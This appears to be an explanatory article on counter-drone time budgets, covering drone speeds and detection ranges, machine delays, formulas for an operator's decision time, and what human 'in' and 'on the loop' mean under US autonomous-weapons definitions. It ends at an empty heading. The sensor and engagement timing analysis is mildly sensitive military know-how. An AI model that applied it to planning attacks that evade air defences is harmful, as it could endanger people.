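# Time budgets for counter-drone fire, and whether speed removes the human decision

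## What a counter-drone time budget is, and what "in the loop" means

A counter-drone time budget is a breakdown of the seconds in which a gun crew or an automated turret can still stop an attacking drone. It starts when the defenders have a usable track, meaning that their sensors follow the object steadily and show it well enough for someone to judge it. It ends at the last moment when a shot can still protect whatever the gun is guarding. In that time, a computer has to work out where to aim, motors have to turn the barrel, the rounds have to reach the drone and, in most arrangements, a person has to decide whether to shoot.

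Small drones leave defenders less time than ordinary aircraft do. Schmidt and Pronk (2021), in *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, a chapter for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, attribute this to size. A small drone reflects little radar energy, so radar cannot track it until it is close. It also has a short range, so its operator may launch it from inside the area that the radar already covers. The weapons suited to such a target also have a short range. As drones get smaller, air defence therefore shrinks from protecting a region to protecting a single point, such as a building, a vehicle or even one person.

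Engineers and officers need a time budget to decide practical matters such as how far out a camera must give a clear picture. Budgets are also important in the argument over autonomous weapons, where people often claim that drones arrive too fast for a human to take part in the decision to fire. To check that claim, readers need to know some terms and roughly what happens between the first radar return and the shot.

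### From detection to shot

When one gun defends against one drone, a sensor first has to *detect* the drone by radar, by camera or by the sound of its motors, with a soldier's own eyes and ears as the last resort. At this point the defenders know only that something is out there. To *track* it, a computer joins successive readings into a path and predicts where the object will be next. To *identify* it, a person or software has to establish what it is and whose it is. It could be an attack drone, a friendly drone returning, a hobbyist's quadcopter or a large bird. Schmidt and Pronk consider identification especially awkward in peacetime, because so many private individuals now fly drones.

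Someone or something must then *decide* whether to fire on this object, under the law and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its people may use force. The system *aims* by turning the gun with motors while a computer calculates the lead, the point ahead of the drone where rounds and target will meet. The gun *fires* a burst. Finally, the crew or the system must *check* the result, which may lead to an all-clear, another attempt, or a warning to the people underneath. An engagement is one attempt on one drone, from aiming to checking the result.

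Military writers often use a six-step version of this sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Schmidt and Pronk apply it to drones, and it maps fairly easily onto the steps above. "Fix" is their word for identification, which they place before tracking, and the final approval to fire falls under "target". In practice, the order is looser and steps can overlap. A drone that is a speck at two kilometres may show its wings and payload at one, so identification can continue during tracking, and a turret can turn towards a suspicious object before anybody has decided to shoot it. Overlapping steps take less time than the sum of their durations. If the turret needs three seconds to turn and the operator needs five to decide, and both start together, the two steps take five seconds in total.

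On an automated turret, machines usually detect, track and aim. Identification is often shared, with software proposing a label and a person looking at the camera picture. Of all the steps, militaries most often reserve the decision for a person. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines that role narrowly in its glossary. A machine may acquire, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and choose the moment to fire, and the operator still counts as the one who selects the target.

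Approving a target and firing at it are separate acts that may be seconds apart. An operator can approve the target while the drone is still out of range, and the machine can then fire once the drone comes within range.

### A drone closing on a gun

Picture a drone flying straight at a gun that stands beside the thing it protects. The drone passes four marks on the way in:

first detection → decision range → effective range → keep-out distance → gun

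*Decision range* is the distance at which the defenders know enough about the object to decide whether to fire. It is usually shorter than the distance at which they first detect it. *Effective range* is the greatest distance at which the gun has a useful chance of a hit. *Keep-out distance* is the nearest distance at which destroying the drone still protects the target. If the drone is hit any closer, its wreckage and explosive may still reach the target.

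In an invented example, a drone flies at 50 metres per second, and the marks are at 3,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 200 metres. For the first 30 seconds after detection, the defenders know about the drone but cannot yet judge it. They can use that time to wake people up and point cameras, but it does not count towards the time budget. The drone then takes 26 seconds to fly from decision range to the keep-out distance. The budget is slightly less than those 26 seconds, because the rounds need time to reach the drone.

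For the first ten of the 26 seconds, the drone is beyond effective range and a shot would probably be wasted, so the operator can keep thinking without losing a useful shot. The time an operator can take without losing a shot is the *free decision time*. After that, each further second reduces the time left to fire. An operator who hesitates may still save the target, but with one burst where there might have been three. Once the *maximum decision time* runs out, no shot can stop the drone before the keep-out distance. *Machine time*, the seconds needed to track the drone, turn the gun and compute the aim, shortens both the free and the maximum decision time. It shortens them less when more of the machine's work can run while the operator is thinking.

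Fog, darkness or a poor camera may make decision range shorter than effective range, so that the gun can reach objects that nobody can yet judge. Free decision time then falls to zero, however good the gun is. Schmidt and Pronk describe the general mismatch, in which defenders can see some tracks that their weapons cannot reach and fail to see others that are well within reach. Counting from first detection therefore usually includes seconds that the operator cannot use.

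### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system observes, decides, acts and observes again. Arrangements differ in where they place a person in that cycle. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing, perhaps because the screen has frozen or she has not made up her mind.

With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval, as Hobbs and Li (2023) define it in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, so the gun does not fire if the operator does not respond. With a human on the loop, the gun fires unless the operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, the gun fires and no one can intervene before the shot.

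| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the operator could have done before the shot | Nearest US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | No shot | Approve the target | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | A shot | Stop the gun | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | A shot | Nothing | Autonomous, without supervision |

The last column follows the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The American terms differ slightly because they depend on who selects the target. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a reader cannot tell from the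 word "autonomous" alone in an American document whether anyone can stop the weapon.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" means that one approval can cover several shots. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, so an operator could use one decision to approve fire on five drones arriving together and remain in the loop. A type of aircraft does not count as a specific group. Suppose a commander permits a turret to fire on any fixed-wing drone that enters a given sector before dawn. This is *advance authorisation*, in which a person permits fire for a set place, period and kind of target before any particular target appears. Under the American definitions, the turret would be selecting its own targets and would be autonomous, even though a person had set every limit.

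The boundary of supervision is also unclear. The US definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker standard than being able to prevent the shot. A gun that an operator could halt only after its first burst might meet that definition, even though the operator would be out of the loop, in the sense used here, for that burst.

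The same weapon can also fit different rows of the table, depending on how it is operated. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan calls the match between the two vocabularies rough and gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American firm Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, able to step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. For a turret with a selectable mode, whether a human is in the loop depends on how the crew has set it.

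The phrase also misleads people about the rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. (The definitions quoted here are those of 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.)

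### Three claims inside "there is no time for a human"

In June 2026, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, on a revised American doctrine for choosing targets. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg for the same story that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements may be compatible, depending on whether each shot counts as a critical decision and on what exactly people supposedly lack the time to do.

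The narrowest claim is that **there is no time to approve each shot**. A time budget can test this by showing whether the maximum decision time is shorter than a trained operator needs to judge one drone. If it is, a crew that insists on approving every drone separately will lose some of its targets. The crew might still approve a group at once, or supervise a gun that fires by default. Hobbs and Li suggest the human-on-the-loop arrangement where a person may not decide fast enough, and taking the person out of the loop where regular communication with an operator is impossible. They write about aircraft and spacecraft in general and give no timings for guns, so their scheme can't determine which arrangement a particular turret needs. But it does show that slow approval alone is not a reason to remove the supervisor.

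**No time to stop a shot** means that the operator cannot notice the warning, understand it and press a button between the moment the system shows its target and the moment it fires. Human supervision is then only nominal. The length of this interval depends on the system's design as well as the drone's speed. A turret that displays its chosen target while the drone is still beyond effective range gives the operator more time than one that displays it as the barrel settles.

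There is no obvious reason why stopping a shot should be quicker than approving one, since the operator has to look at the same picture and make the same judgement about what the object is. Stopping and approving differ in what happens when time runs out. If the gun needs approval, a drone may get through, whereas a gun that fires by default may fire at the wrong target.

The claim that there is **no time for any human judgement** includes judgement exercised beforehand, so a drone's speed cannot prove it. Well before an attack, a commander can decide which sector a turret may cover, at what hours and against what kind of object. Schmidt and Pronk want some of this work done early as part of ordinary air defence, with rules of engagement and delegated authority in place before they are needed. Showing that even this was impossible would require different evidence, such as an attack of a kind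 nobody had foreseen, or a convoy that had to switch on its guns in unfamiliar country with no chance to set limits.

Whether judgement made in advance is good enough is a separate and harder dispute, because such judgement goes out of date. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation which reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a lone tank somewhere in the area. The same problem arises with a turret when a friendly drone comes home early through a sector that the commander had declared hostile until dawn. The commander had plenty of time to decide, but decided without seeing the object that the gun would fire on.

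## Step one: how far away the drone is seen and how fast it comes

The first step in a time budget is to divide the distance between the drone and whatever the gun protects by the speed at which that distance shrinks. The result is the *gross time*, the seconds until impact if nobody does anything.

gross time (s) = distance (m) ÷ closing speed (m/s)

Published drone speeds are usually in kilometres per hour, and dividing by 3.6 converts them to metres per second. A drone at 180 km/h covers 50 metres every second, so a crew that detects it at 1,500 metres has 30 seconds, minus the machine's delays, the rounds' flight time and the time the drone would take to cross the keep-out distance.

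Closing speed can differ from the speed in a data sheet. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises a quadcopter's speed from 15 to 25 metres per second and cuts its flight time over 500 metres from 33 seconds to 20, but would have little effect on a jet drone flying at 100 metres per second. A drone heading past the target closes more slowly, at its speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its path and the line to the target. At 60 degrees, the closing speed is half the drone's speed. But the drone may turn in at any moment, so a cautious time budget is based on a drone flying straight at the target.

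### How fast the drones fly

The best-documented speeds are for the Geran drones, Russia's versions of Iran's Shahed attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. Most of the figures come from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, which takes apart downed drones. A speed inferred from an engine and an airframe is weaker evidence than a radar track, so comparing the two is useful where both exist.

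Sources differ little on the speed of the propeller-driven Geran-2. *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)*, a page on HUR's War & Sanctions portal, lists a declared speed of 150–180 km/h, and the Kyiv Independent gives a maximum of about 185 km/h.

The speed of the jet-powered drones is less certain. HUR puts the Geran-3 at 300–370 km/h, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025). It reaches its top speed mainly over defended areas and in the final descent, which is when gun crews face it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, gives a cruising speed of 290–330 km/h in an analysis carried by 112.ua. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists about 600 km/h for the Iranian original, the Shahed-238, and notes reports that a different engine could take the Geran-3 to 550–600 km/h. A crew that knows only that a "jet Shahed" is coming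 could be wrong about its speed by a factor of two.

The Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h, according to HUR figures reported in Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* (2026). The first version of the Geran-5 cruises at 450–600 km/h, according to ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia’s new Geran-5 UAV* (2026). In November 2026, HUR described a smaller model, the K5-K, which cruises at over 450 km/h. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it can reach 1,000 km/h in its terminal dive. UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* (2026) summarises the same statement but gives 1,000 km/h as the speed during "certain maneuvers". The difference matters for a time budget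 because a speed reached only in the dive applies only to the last part of the approach.

A few reported observations of Geran-5s in flight can be compared with these numbers. *The Shahed Is Evolving*, from the newsletter austereaero, mentions one that a Ukrainian regiment reportedly intercepted at about 425 km/h, slightly below HUR's range of cruising speeds. In October, observers posted tracks of 487 and 760 km/h over northern Ukraine, but nobody has confirmed what those aircraft were, according to UA.News' *Russian Geran-5 drones could have reached speeds of up to 800 km/h* (2026). The K5-K makes the faster track more plausible than it looked at the time, but one unidentified track is weak evidence for a planning speed.

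The speed of smaller drones varies so much with motor, battery and load that a single figure would mislead. These drones include ordinary quadcopters, which may drop a grenade rather than crash into a target, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using a live camera feed. They also include loitering munitions such as Russia's Lancet, which circle until they find a target and then dive. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, explain that the Lancet has to cruise fairly fast because of its missile-like body, but they don't give a speed. The first three rows of the table therefore use round numbers assumed for planning, which a crew should replace with speeds observed in its own sector.

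| Drone | Cruise | Terminal dive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 36–72 km/h (10–20 m/s) | No separate value | Assumption |
| FPV attack drone | 72–144 km/h (20–40 m/s) | No separate value | Assumption |
| Lancet type | 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 288 km/h (80 m/s) | Assumption |
| Geran-2 | 150–180 km/h (42–50 m/s) | No separate value | War & Sanctions |
| Geran-3 | 290–330 km/h (81–92 m/s) | Up to 370 km/h (103 m/s) | 112.ua for cruise, Ukrainska Pravda for the dive |
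| Geran-4 | Up to 500 km/h (139 m/s) | No separate value | Rozouvan |
| Geran-5, first version | 450–600 km/h (125–167 m/s) | No separate value | ArmyInform |
| Geran-5 K5-K | Over 450 km/h (125 m/s) | Up to 1,000 km/h (278 m/s) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

When a drone speeds up on the way in, the time for each stretch has to be calculated separately, by dividing its length by the drone's speed over it. Suppose a crew detects a K5-K at 5,000 metres, and it cruises for 3,000 metres and dives for the last 2,000. The cruise takes 24 seconds and the dive about seven, so the gross time is 31 seconds. Using the cruising speed for the whole distance would give 40 seconds, and using the dive speed would give 18. A short-range gun can fire only during the last stretch, so its firing time depends on the dive speed.

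### How far away a sensor picks them up

Detection distances are harder to establish than speeds, and the most exact figures come from companies that sell counter-drone equipment. Lidar News' *Hall Lidar Reveals Acoustic Drone Detection* gives a claimed range of 200 metres for a single acoustic unit and about 500 for several working together. Army Recognition (2026) reported that Picket Defense Systems, an American firm, claims 90 to 120 metres for its Inferno gun turret, which detects drones by sound and sight, without radar.

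Researchers tend to give vaguer detection ranges. In *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a summary of a NATO research group's findings, Dominicus puts acoustic detection at a few hundred metres and calls a soldier's own detection range "limited". Watling and Bronk expect the camera on an ordinary remote weapon station to find a drone within several kilometres if another sensor has given it an accurate direction to search. In *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) write that fire-control radars detect smaller drones only at short range.

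| Sensor | Maker's claim | Researchers' estimate | What the crew learns at first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | None used here | Short against small, low drones (Pettyjohn and Campbell) | Position and speed, sometimes type |
| Radio receiver | None used here | Nothing if the drone has no radio link (Dominicus) | That a drone is near, perhaps its type and its operator's position |
| Camera with a direction to search | None used here | Several kilometres (Watling and Bronk) | A dot that grows into a shape |
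| Microphones | 200 m alone, about 500 m in a network (Lidar News) | A few hundred metres (Dominicus) | Direction, often type |
| Inferno's microphones and cameras | 90–120 m (Army Recognition) | No independent figure | A target to fire at, according to the maker |
| Unaided soldier | Not applicable | "Limited" (Dominicus) | A sound or a speck |

None of these distances comes from an independent trial. A crew can use them as a first guess, but the only reliable distance is one it has measured itself, at its own position and against the kind of drone it expects.

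### Why real distances fall short

Radar detects smaller targets at shorter range, but the range falls proportionally less than the target's reflecting area. The pulse spreads out on its way to the drone and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. Detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the reflecting area. If a radar can just detect an aircraft with a reflecting area of one square metre at 20 kilometres, it can detect a drone with a hundredth of that area at about 6.3 kilometres, all else being equal.

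Clutter, the unwanted echoes from everything other than the target, makes a drone harder to pick out. Air-defence radars usually filter out slow objects, whose echoes shift only slightly in frequency. To detect a slow drone, the crew has to relax that filter, which Watling and Bronk say crowds the display with false returns. Birds are especially hard to tell from drones because, as Dominicus notes, their echoes, speeds and flight paths can all be similar. A drone's echo may therefore be on the screen for some time before the crew has reason to pay attention to it.

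Crews near the front may also keep the radar switched off. According to Watling and Bronk, an enemy can usually detect an active radar from about 50 per cent further away than the radar can detect targets. A radar that finds drones at four kilometres would be detectable from about six. Watling and Bronk conclude that active radar is better for aiming, which needs only short bursts of transmission, than for the initial search. If the radar is off during the search, the time budget starts at the shorter range of a sensor that is harder to detect.

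Radio receivers emit no signals that would reveal their position, but they can detect a drone only if it transmits. A reconnaissance drone has to send its pictures home, so a receiver can pick up that signal. An attack drone that follows a programmed route may transmit nothing, and Dominicus adds that an operator can hide a control link in ordinary mobile-phone traffic. Cameras lose range quickly in fog, rain or dust, although drones also fly badly in such weather.

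Microphones work less well in wind and background noise, and they are hard to use over large areas. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020), a survey of detection research, describes an array of 24 microphones that tracked a drone's path well, but not over a large area.

Sound also arrives late, because it travels at only about 340 metres per second. The noise a drone makes at 500 metres takes 1.5 seconds to reach the microphone. In that time a Geran-2 flies another 75 metres, which hardly changes the budget, but a K5-K diving at 1,000 km/h would cover over 400 metres. When the sound reached the microphone, the K5-K would be a third of a second from impact, although dividing 500 metres by its speed gives 1.8 seconds. The time left to respond therefore depends on whether a claimed acoustic range refers to where the drone was when it made the sound or where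 it was when the alarm went off.

### The radar horizon, and the trees in front of it

Low flight shortens the range of every sensor that needs a clear line to the target. For radar over smooth ground, the limit comes from the curve of the Earth:

radar horizon (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √drone height), with heights in metres

The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because the atmosphere normally bends radio waves slightly downwards. War & Sanctions lists a working altitude of 60 to 4,000 metres for the Geran-2. If a radar antenna is four metres above the ground, for example on a vehicle, and the drone approaches at 60 metres, the square roots are 2 and about 7.7, and the horizon is about 40 kilometres away. At 4,000 metres, the same drone would rise above the horizon at about 270 kilometres.

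A drone flying at 180 km/h takes over 13 minutes to cover even 40 kilometres, so the curve of the Earth is seldom the reason a gun crew runs short of time. Nearby obstacles are a much bigger problem. If a line of trees 20 metres tall stands 500 metres in front of the same radar, the line of sight has to climb 16 metres over that distance to clear the treetops. At that rate it reaches 60 metres, the drone's height, 1,750 metres from the radar, and the trees hide the drone until it gets there. This cuts the detection range from 40 kilometres to less than two, and the warning time from 13 minutes to 35 seconds. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that sensors on aircraft avoid this problem, and sensors placed further forward can also help.

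### From first detection to decision range

A drone can be first detected well beyond decision range, as human eyesight illustrates. A person with normal vision can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across, and can read a letter on an optician's chart when it is roughly five times that size. A quadcopter 30 centimetres wide spans one sixtieth of a degree at about 1,000 metres and five sixtieths at about 200. So in perfect light a soldier might notice a speck at a kilometre but not make out its shape until 200 metres. For a Geran-2, with its wingspan of 2.5 metres, the same calculation gives 8.6 and 1.7 kilometres. These are upper limits from geometry, and haze, darkness or a busy background will reduce them. A zoom lens increases both distances but keeps their ratio similar.

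Watling and Bronk separate *classification*, working out what a drone is doing, from *discrimination*, working out whose it is. Shape can help with classification, since a quadcopter usually carries its load on the outside and a good picture may reveal a grenade, but discrimination is harder. By their account, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent an attack drone along the path that American drones used to return to a base in Jordan, and the defenders mistook it for one of their own, an error that a sharper camera might not have prevented.

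Other clues come from behaviour, which takes time to observe. Watling and Bronk suggest that a drone flying low on a fixed course and transmitting constantly is probably an FPV heading for a target it has already found. To know that the course is fixed, however, the defenders have to watch it for a while, and the drone keeps coming as they do:

decision range = distance at first detection − speed × time needed to identify

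Speed therefore affects the budget twice, because a faster drone leaves less time in total and identifying it takes up a larger share of that time. Suppose the defenders behind the trees need ten seconds of tracking before they can tell what they are looking at. In that time, a Geran-2 at 50 metres per second flies from 1,750 metres away to 1,250, which leaves 25 seconds. A Geran-3 at 103 metres per second gets to 720 metres, which leaves seven seconds, little more than a quarter as long, although it is only about twice as fast.

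### Seconds for each class of drone

The next table divides three first-detection distances by the speeds given earlier. The low case is 120 metres, the most that Picket claims for the Inferno. The middle case is the 500 metres claimed for networked microphones. The high case is 3,000 metres, a reasonable reading of "several kilometres" for a camera that has a direction to search. In each cell, the shorter time is for the drone's highest speed and the longer for its lowest.

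| Drone | Low case: 120 m | 500 m | High case: 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 6–12 s | 25–50 s | 150–300 s |
| FPV attack drone | 3–6 s | 13–25 s | 75–150 s |
| Lancet type | 1.5–4 s | 6–17 s | 38–100 s |
| Geran-2 | 2.4–2.9 s | 10–12 s | 60–72 s |
| Geran-3 | 1.2–1.5 s | 5–6 s | 29–37 s |
| Geran-4 (top speed only) | 0.9 s | 3.6 s | 22 s |
| Geran-5, first version | 0.7–1 s | 3–4 s | 18–24 s |
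| Geran-5 K5-K | 0.4–1 s | 1.8–4 s | 11–24 s |

A Geran-2 flying at 150 km/h reaches its target 72 seconds after a camera detects it at 3,000 metres, but less than three seconds after a first warning at 120 metres. Anyone who says that drones of a certain type "leave no time" is therefore also making an assumption about the sensor, and should state it. The Kyiv Independent writes that mobile gun teams may have just a few seconds to shoot down a Shahed. At 185 km/h, a drone covers about 260 metres in five seconds, so the remark fits a crew that sees the drone late or has it within range only briefly as it passes.

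The high case is an optimistic estimate of the defender's time, especially in the upper rows. A small quadcopter 3,000 metres away may be a few grey pixels, and if the picture becomes good enough only at 600 metres, the 75 to 150 seconds for an FPV drone shrink to between 15 and 30. Even in the high case, the defender has little time against the jets. Beskrestnov considers the Geran-5 too fast for mobile gun teams, although austereaero reported that a spokesman for Ukraine's air force said robotic turrets had shot some down. Crews also can't plan only for slow drones, since 105 of the 317 drones that Russia launched on the night of 8 November 2026 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

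The Inferno is designed for the cases in the left-hand column. Its rotating dome holds dozens of fixed barrels pointing in different directions, so it doesn't have to swing a single gun towards the drone. Picket says that it detects drones at 90 to 120 metres and stops them between 120 and 40 metres. An FPV drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover the detection distance in three to four seconds. If the turret has to hit the drone before it comes within 40 metres, it has 1.7 to 2.7 seconds, the time the drone takes to fly 50 to 80 metres. The turret also detects drones only once they are within its claimed firing range, so an operator who wanted to approve the shot would have no free decision time.

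Those seconds depend entirely on the maker's claims. SlashGear's *New US Defense System Uses Sound To Target Drones* notes that there is no independent evidence of how the turret performs, and raises the possibility that troops would already be in danger from a drone that close. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has selected the Inferno for live tests, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon picks Picket’s rotating turret for counter-drone test*. If those tests show a detection range of only 60 metres, the same FPV drone would reach the 40-metre line two thirds of a second after detection.

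## Step two: subtract what the machine needs and find the time left for a decision

Dividing a drone's distance by its speed gives the time until impact, but the gun and its sensors use some of that time. The operator has the rest to decide, so a crew needs to know how long each delay in its system lasts.

Published figures for the separate steps are hard to find. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have modelled the sequence from detection to interception at least twice. *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018) leaves the timing to a more detailed future model. *System Analysis of Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems Kill Chain in an Operational Environment* (Tan, Van Bossuyt and Hale, 2021) reports the effect of slow steps on the result but does not give the time for each one. The delays used below are therefore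 illustrative, and a crew should replace them with times measured on its own equipment.

### Where the machine's seconds go

Each radar echo gives one position, and tracking software needs several to work out a path. If a rotating radar sweeps past the drone every two seconds and the software needs three echoes, the track appears four seconds after the first echo. A Geran-2 at 50 metres per second flies 200 metres in that time. A radar that steers its beam electronically can check a suspicious echo again almost at once, which makes the wait much shorter.

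The next step is to point a camera at the track. Bullard and colleagues reproduce test results for a portable radar that measured direction to within one degree. At 1,700 metres, roughly where that radar first detected a small quadcopter, an error of one degree either way places the drone somewhere in a strip about 60 metres wide. A camera can view the whole strip, but a quadcopter 30 centimetres across would then span only six or seven of the 1,280 pixels across a basic high-definition picture. A person or software must find the moving dot, centre it and zoom in before the picture can inform a decision.

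People often add to this delay. Dominicus describes systems in which a radar operator passes each contact to a camera operator and a third person fires the weapon. The first two may also have to refer the decision to a higher level of command. He wants to automate the handover mainly to save staff, because an air base could not keep such a crew on duty all year, but automation would also save the seconds the crew spends talking.

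The time needed to turn the gun depends on where it was pointing. At 60 degrees per second, a quarter-turn takes 1.5 seconds and a half-turn takes three, plus the time to speed up, brake and stop shaking. A gun that fires before it has settled will probably miss, because an aiming error of a tenth of a degree puts a round 2.6 metres off at 1,500 metres, slightly more than the wingspan of a Geran-2.

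A computer can calculate the aim very quickly once it has good measurements, but getting them can take longer. Suppose a drone crosses in front of the gun at 50 metres per second and the rounds take two seconds to reach it. The gun must aim 100 metres ahead of the drone, and a 3 per cent error in the measured speed moves the aim by three metres. A little more tracking reduces the error, so the gun may have to fire again if tracking is cut short.

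The rounds then have to reach the drone. Their flight time is the distance divided by their average speed, which is lower than their speed leaving the barrel because air resistance slows them. Firing the burst also takes time. A gun that fires ten rounds a second needs two seconds to fire 20. Afterwards the crew needs time to see whether the drone is falling before firing a second burst.

Safety procedures and preparing the weapon also cause delays. Bullard and colleagues include the time needed to arm and reload the weapon. In Tan and colleagues' example of an imaginary airport, the defenders wait for people to leave the area before they bring a drone down, and the simulation treats this wait as a later engagement.

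Crews should avoid counting a delay twice. The time budget starts at decision range, so it already leaves out the seconds that the radar and camera spent getting a usable picture. Machine time should include only the remaining work, mostly turning the gun, letting it settle and refining the aim.

### Two limits on the decision

Let Rd be the decision range, Re the effective range and Rk the keep-out distance, all in metres, and let v be the drone's speed in metres per second. Let m be the machine time, f the rounds' flight time and b the duration of the burst, all in seconds.

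Suppose the operator takes T seconds to decide after the drone reaches decision range. The machine then needs m seconds, and the first rounds arrive f seconds later. By then the drone has flown v × (T + m + f) metres. The gun has lost no useful shot if the drone is only now crossing effective range, which means that it has flown Rd − Re metres. Setting the two distances equal and solving for T gives the free decision time:

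free decision time = (Rd − Re) ÷ v − m − f

For the latest possible decision, the drone can fly on to the keep-out distance, but the whole burst has to reach it by then:

maximum decision time = (Rd − Rk) ÷ v − m − f − b

If the free decision time is negative, it counts as zero, and the operator loses shots from the start. If the maximum is negative, the gun cannot protect the target however quickly anyone decides.

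Before the first limit, the operator can take time to decide without losing any shots. Between the two limits, further delay leaves the crew with fewer shots. After the second, a decision comes too late, and the crew can only warn people to take cover or hope that another weapon stops the drone.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the length of the middle zone, (Re − Rk) ÷ v − b, which does not depend on decision range. So if the operator already has some free time, a better camera adds more but does not change the number of shots the gun can fire once the drone is in range.

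Free decision time can also make a poor gun look good. If a gun's effective range falls from 1,500 metres to 750, the operator has longer to think before losing a shot, but only because the gun can fire fewer shots. A comparison of two systems therefore needs both limits.

### Four illustrative cases

The first two cases use a gun with an effective range of 1,500 metres and a keep-out distance of 200 metres. Its machine time is three seconds, its flight time two seconds and its burst two seconds. The other two cases use a small turret with an effective range of 300 metres and a keep-out distance of 30 metres. Its machine time is one second, its flight time half a second and its burst one second.

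A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second from a decision range of 5,000 metres takes 3,500 ÷ 50 = 70 seconds to come within effective range. Subtracting five seconds for the machine and the rounds' flight leaves 65 seconds of free decision time. The drone takes 4,800 ÷ 50 = 96 seconds to reach the keep-out distance, and subtracting seven seconds leaves a maximum of 89 seconds.

| Illustrative case | Decision range | Speed | Free decision time | Maximum decision time | Most bursts possible |
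|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 5,000 m | 50 m/s | 65 s | 89 s | 5 |
| Jet drone | 5,000 m | 150 m/s | 18 s | 25 s | 2 |
| FPV drone seen early | 500 m | 30 m/s | 5 s | 13 s | 4 |
| FPV drone seen late | 150 m | 35 m/s | None | 0.9 s | 1 |

The last column assumes that the crew waits to see the result of each burst before firing again. Checking and re-aiming take two seconds with the gun and one with the turret. In the first three cases, the operator can fire all of those bursts only if she decides within the free decision time. In the fourth, she has to decide within 0.9 seconds or there is no time for even one burst.

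The operator can take over a minute to decide on the propeller drone before the delay matters. Deciding after 70 seconds leaves time for four bursts, and deciding after 80 leaves time for two. The first bursts lost are those at the longest range, which are the least likely to hit, so a short overrun reduces the chance of a hit proportionally less than it reduces the number of bursts.

The jet is three times as fast, but the time left for a decision falls by more than two thirds, because the machine and the rounds still take five seconds. The gun also has time for fewer bursts, so the jet is more likely to get through, even if the operator decides well within the limit. If each burst had an even chance of a hit, independently of the others, five bursts would stop the drone 97 per cent of the time and two would stop it 75 per cent of the time.

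In the two FPV cases, the time left for a decision depends heavily on how far away the drone is when the defenders can first judge it. At 500 metres, the operator has five seconds before losing a shot and 13 seconds before it is too late. At 150 metres, the drone is already well within the turret's effective range. Even if the operator approved the shot instantly, the drone would be about 60 metres away when the burst ended, leaving no time for another.

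In that last case, the drone needs 3.4 seconds to reach the keep-out distance, and the turret and its rounds use 2.5 of them. Removing the operator would save the one burst that a slow decision would lose, but it would not make room for a second. Detecting the drone further out would help more. Rearranging the second formula shows how much further, for an operator who needs D seconds:

required decision range = Rk + v × (D + m + f + b)

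If the operator needs five seconds to decide, a figure assumed only for the arithmetic, the turret has to give her a usable picture of the FPV drone at about 290 metres, and the larger gun has to give her one of the jet at 2,000 metres. These distances leave time for only one burst from each weapon. To give her five seconds without losing any shots, the turret would need a usable picture at about 530 metres and the larger gun at 3,000 metres.

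The same arithmetic helps in reading a manufacturer's "reaction time". With the larger gun's assumed delays, the first round leaves the barrel three seconds after the decision and reaches the target after five, and the burst ends after seven. Counting from the first radar echo adds the radar's four seconds. A manufacturer could truthfully quote any of these figures. The jet flies 600 metres in the four seconds between the first shot and the end of the burst, so a buyer should ask what starts the clock, what stops it and how far the gun had to turn in the test.

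### When the assumptions fail

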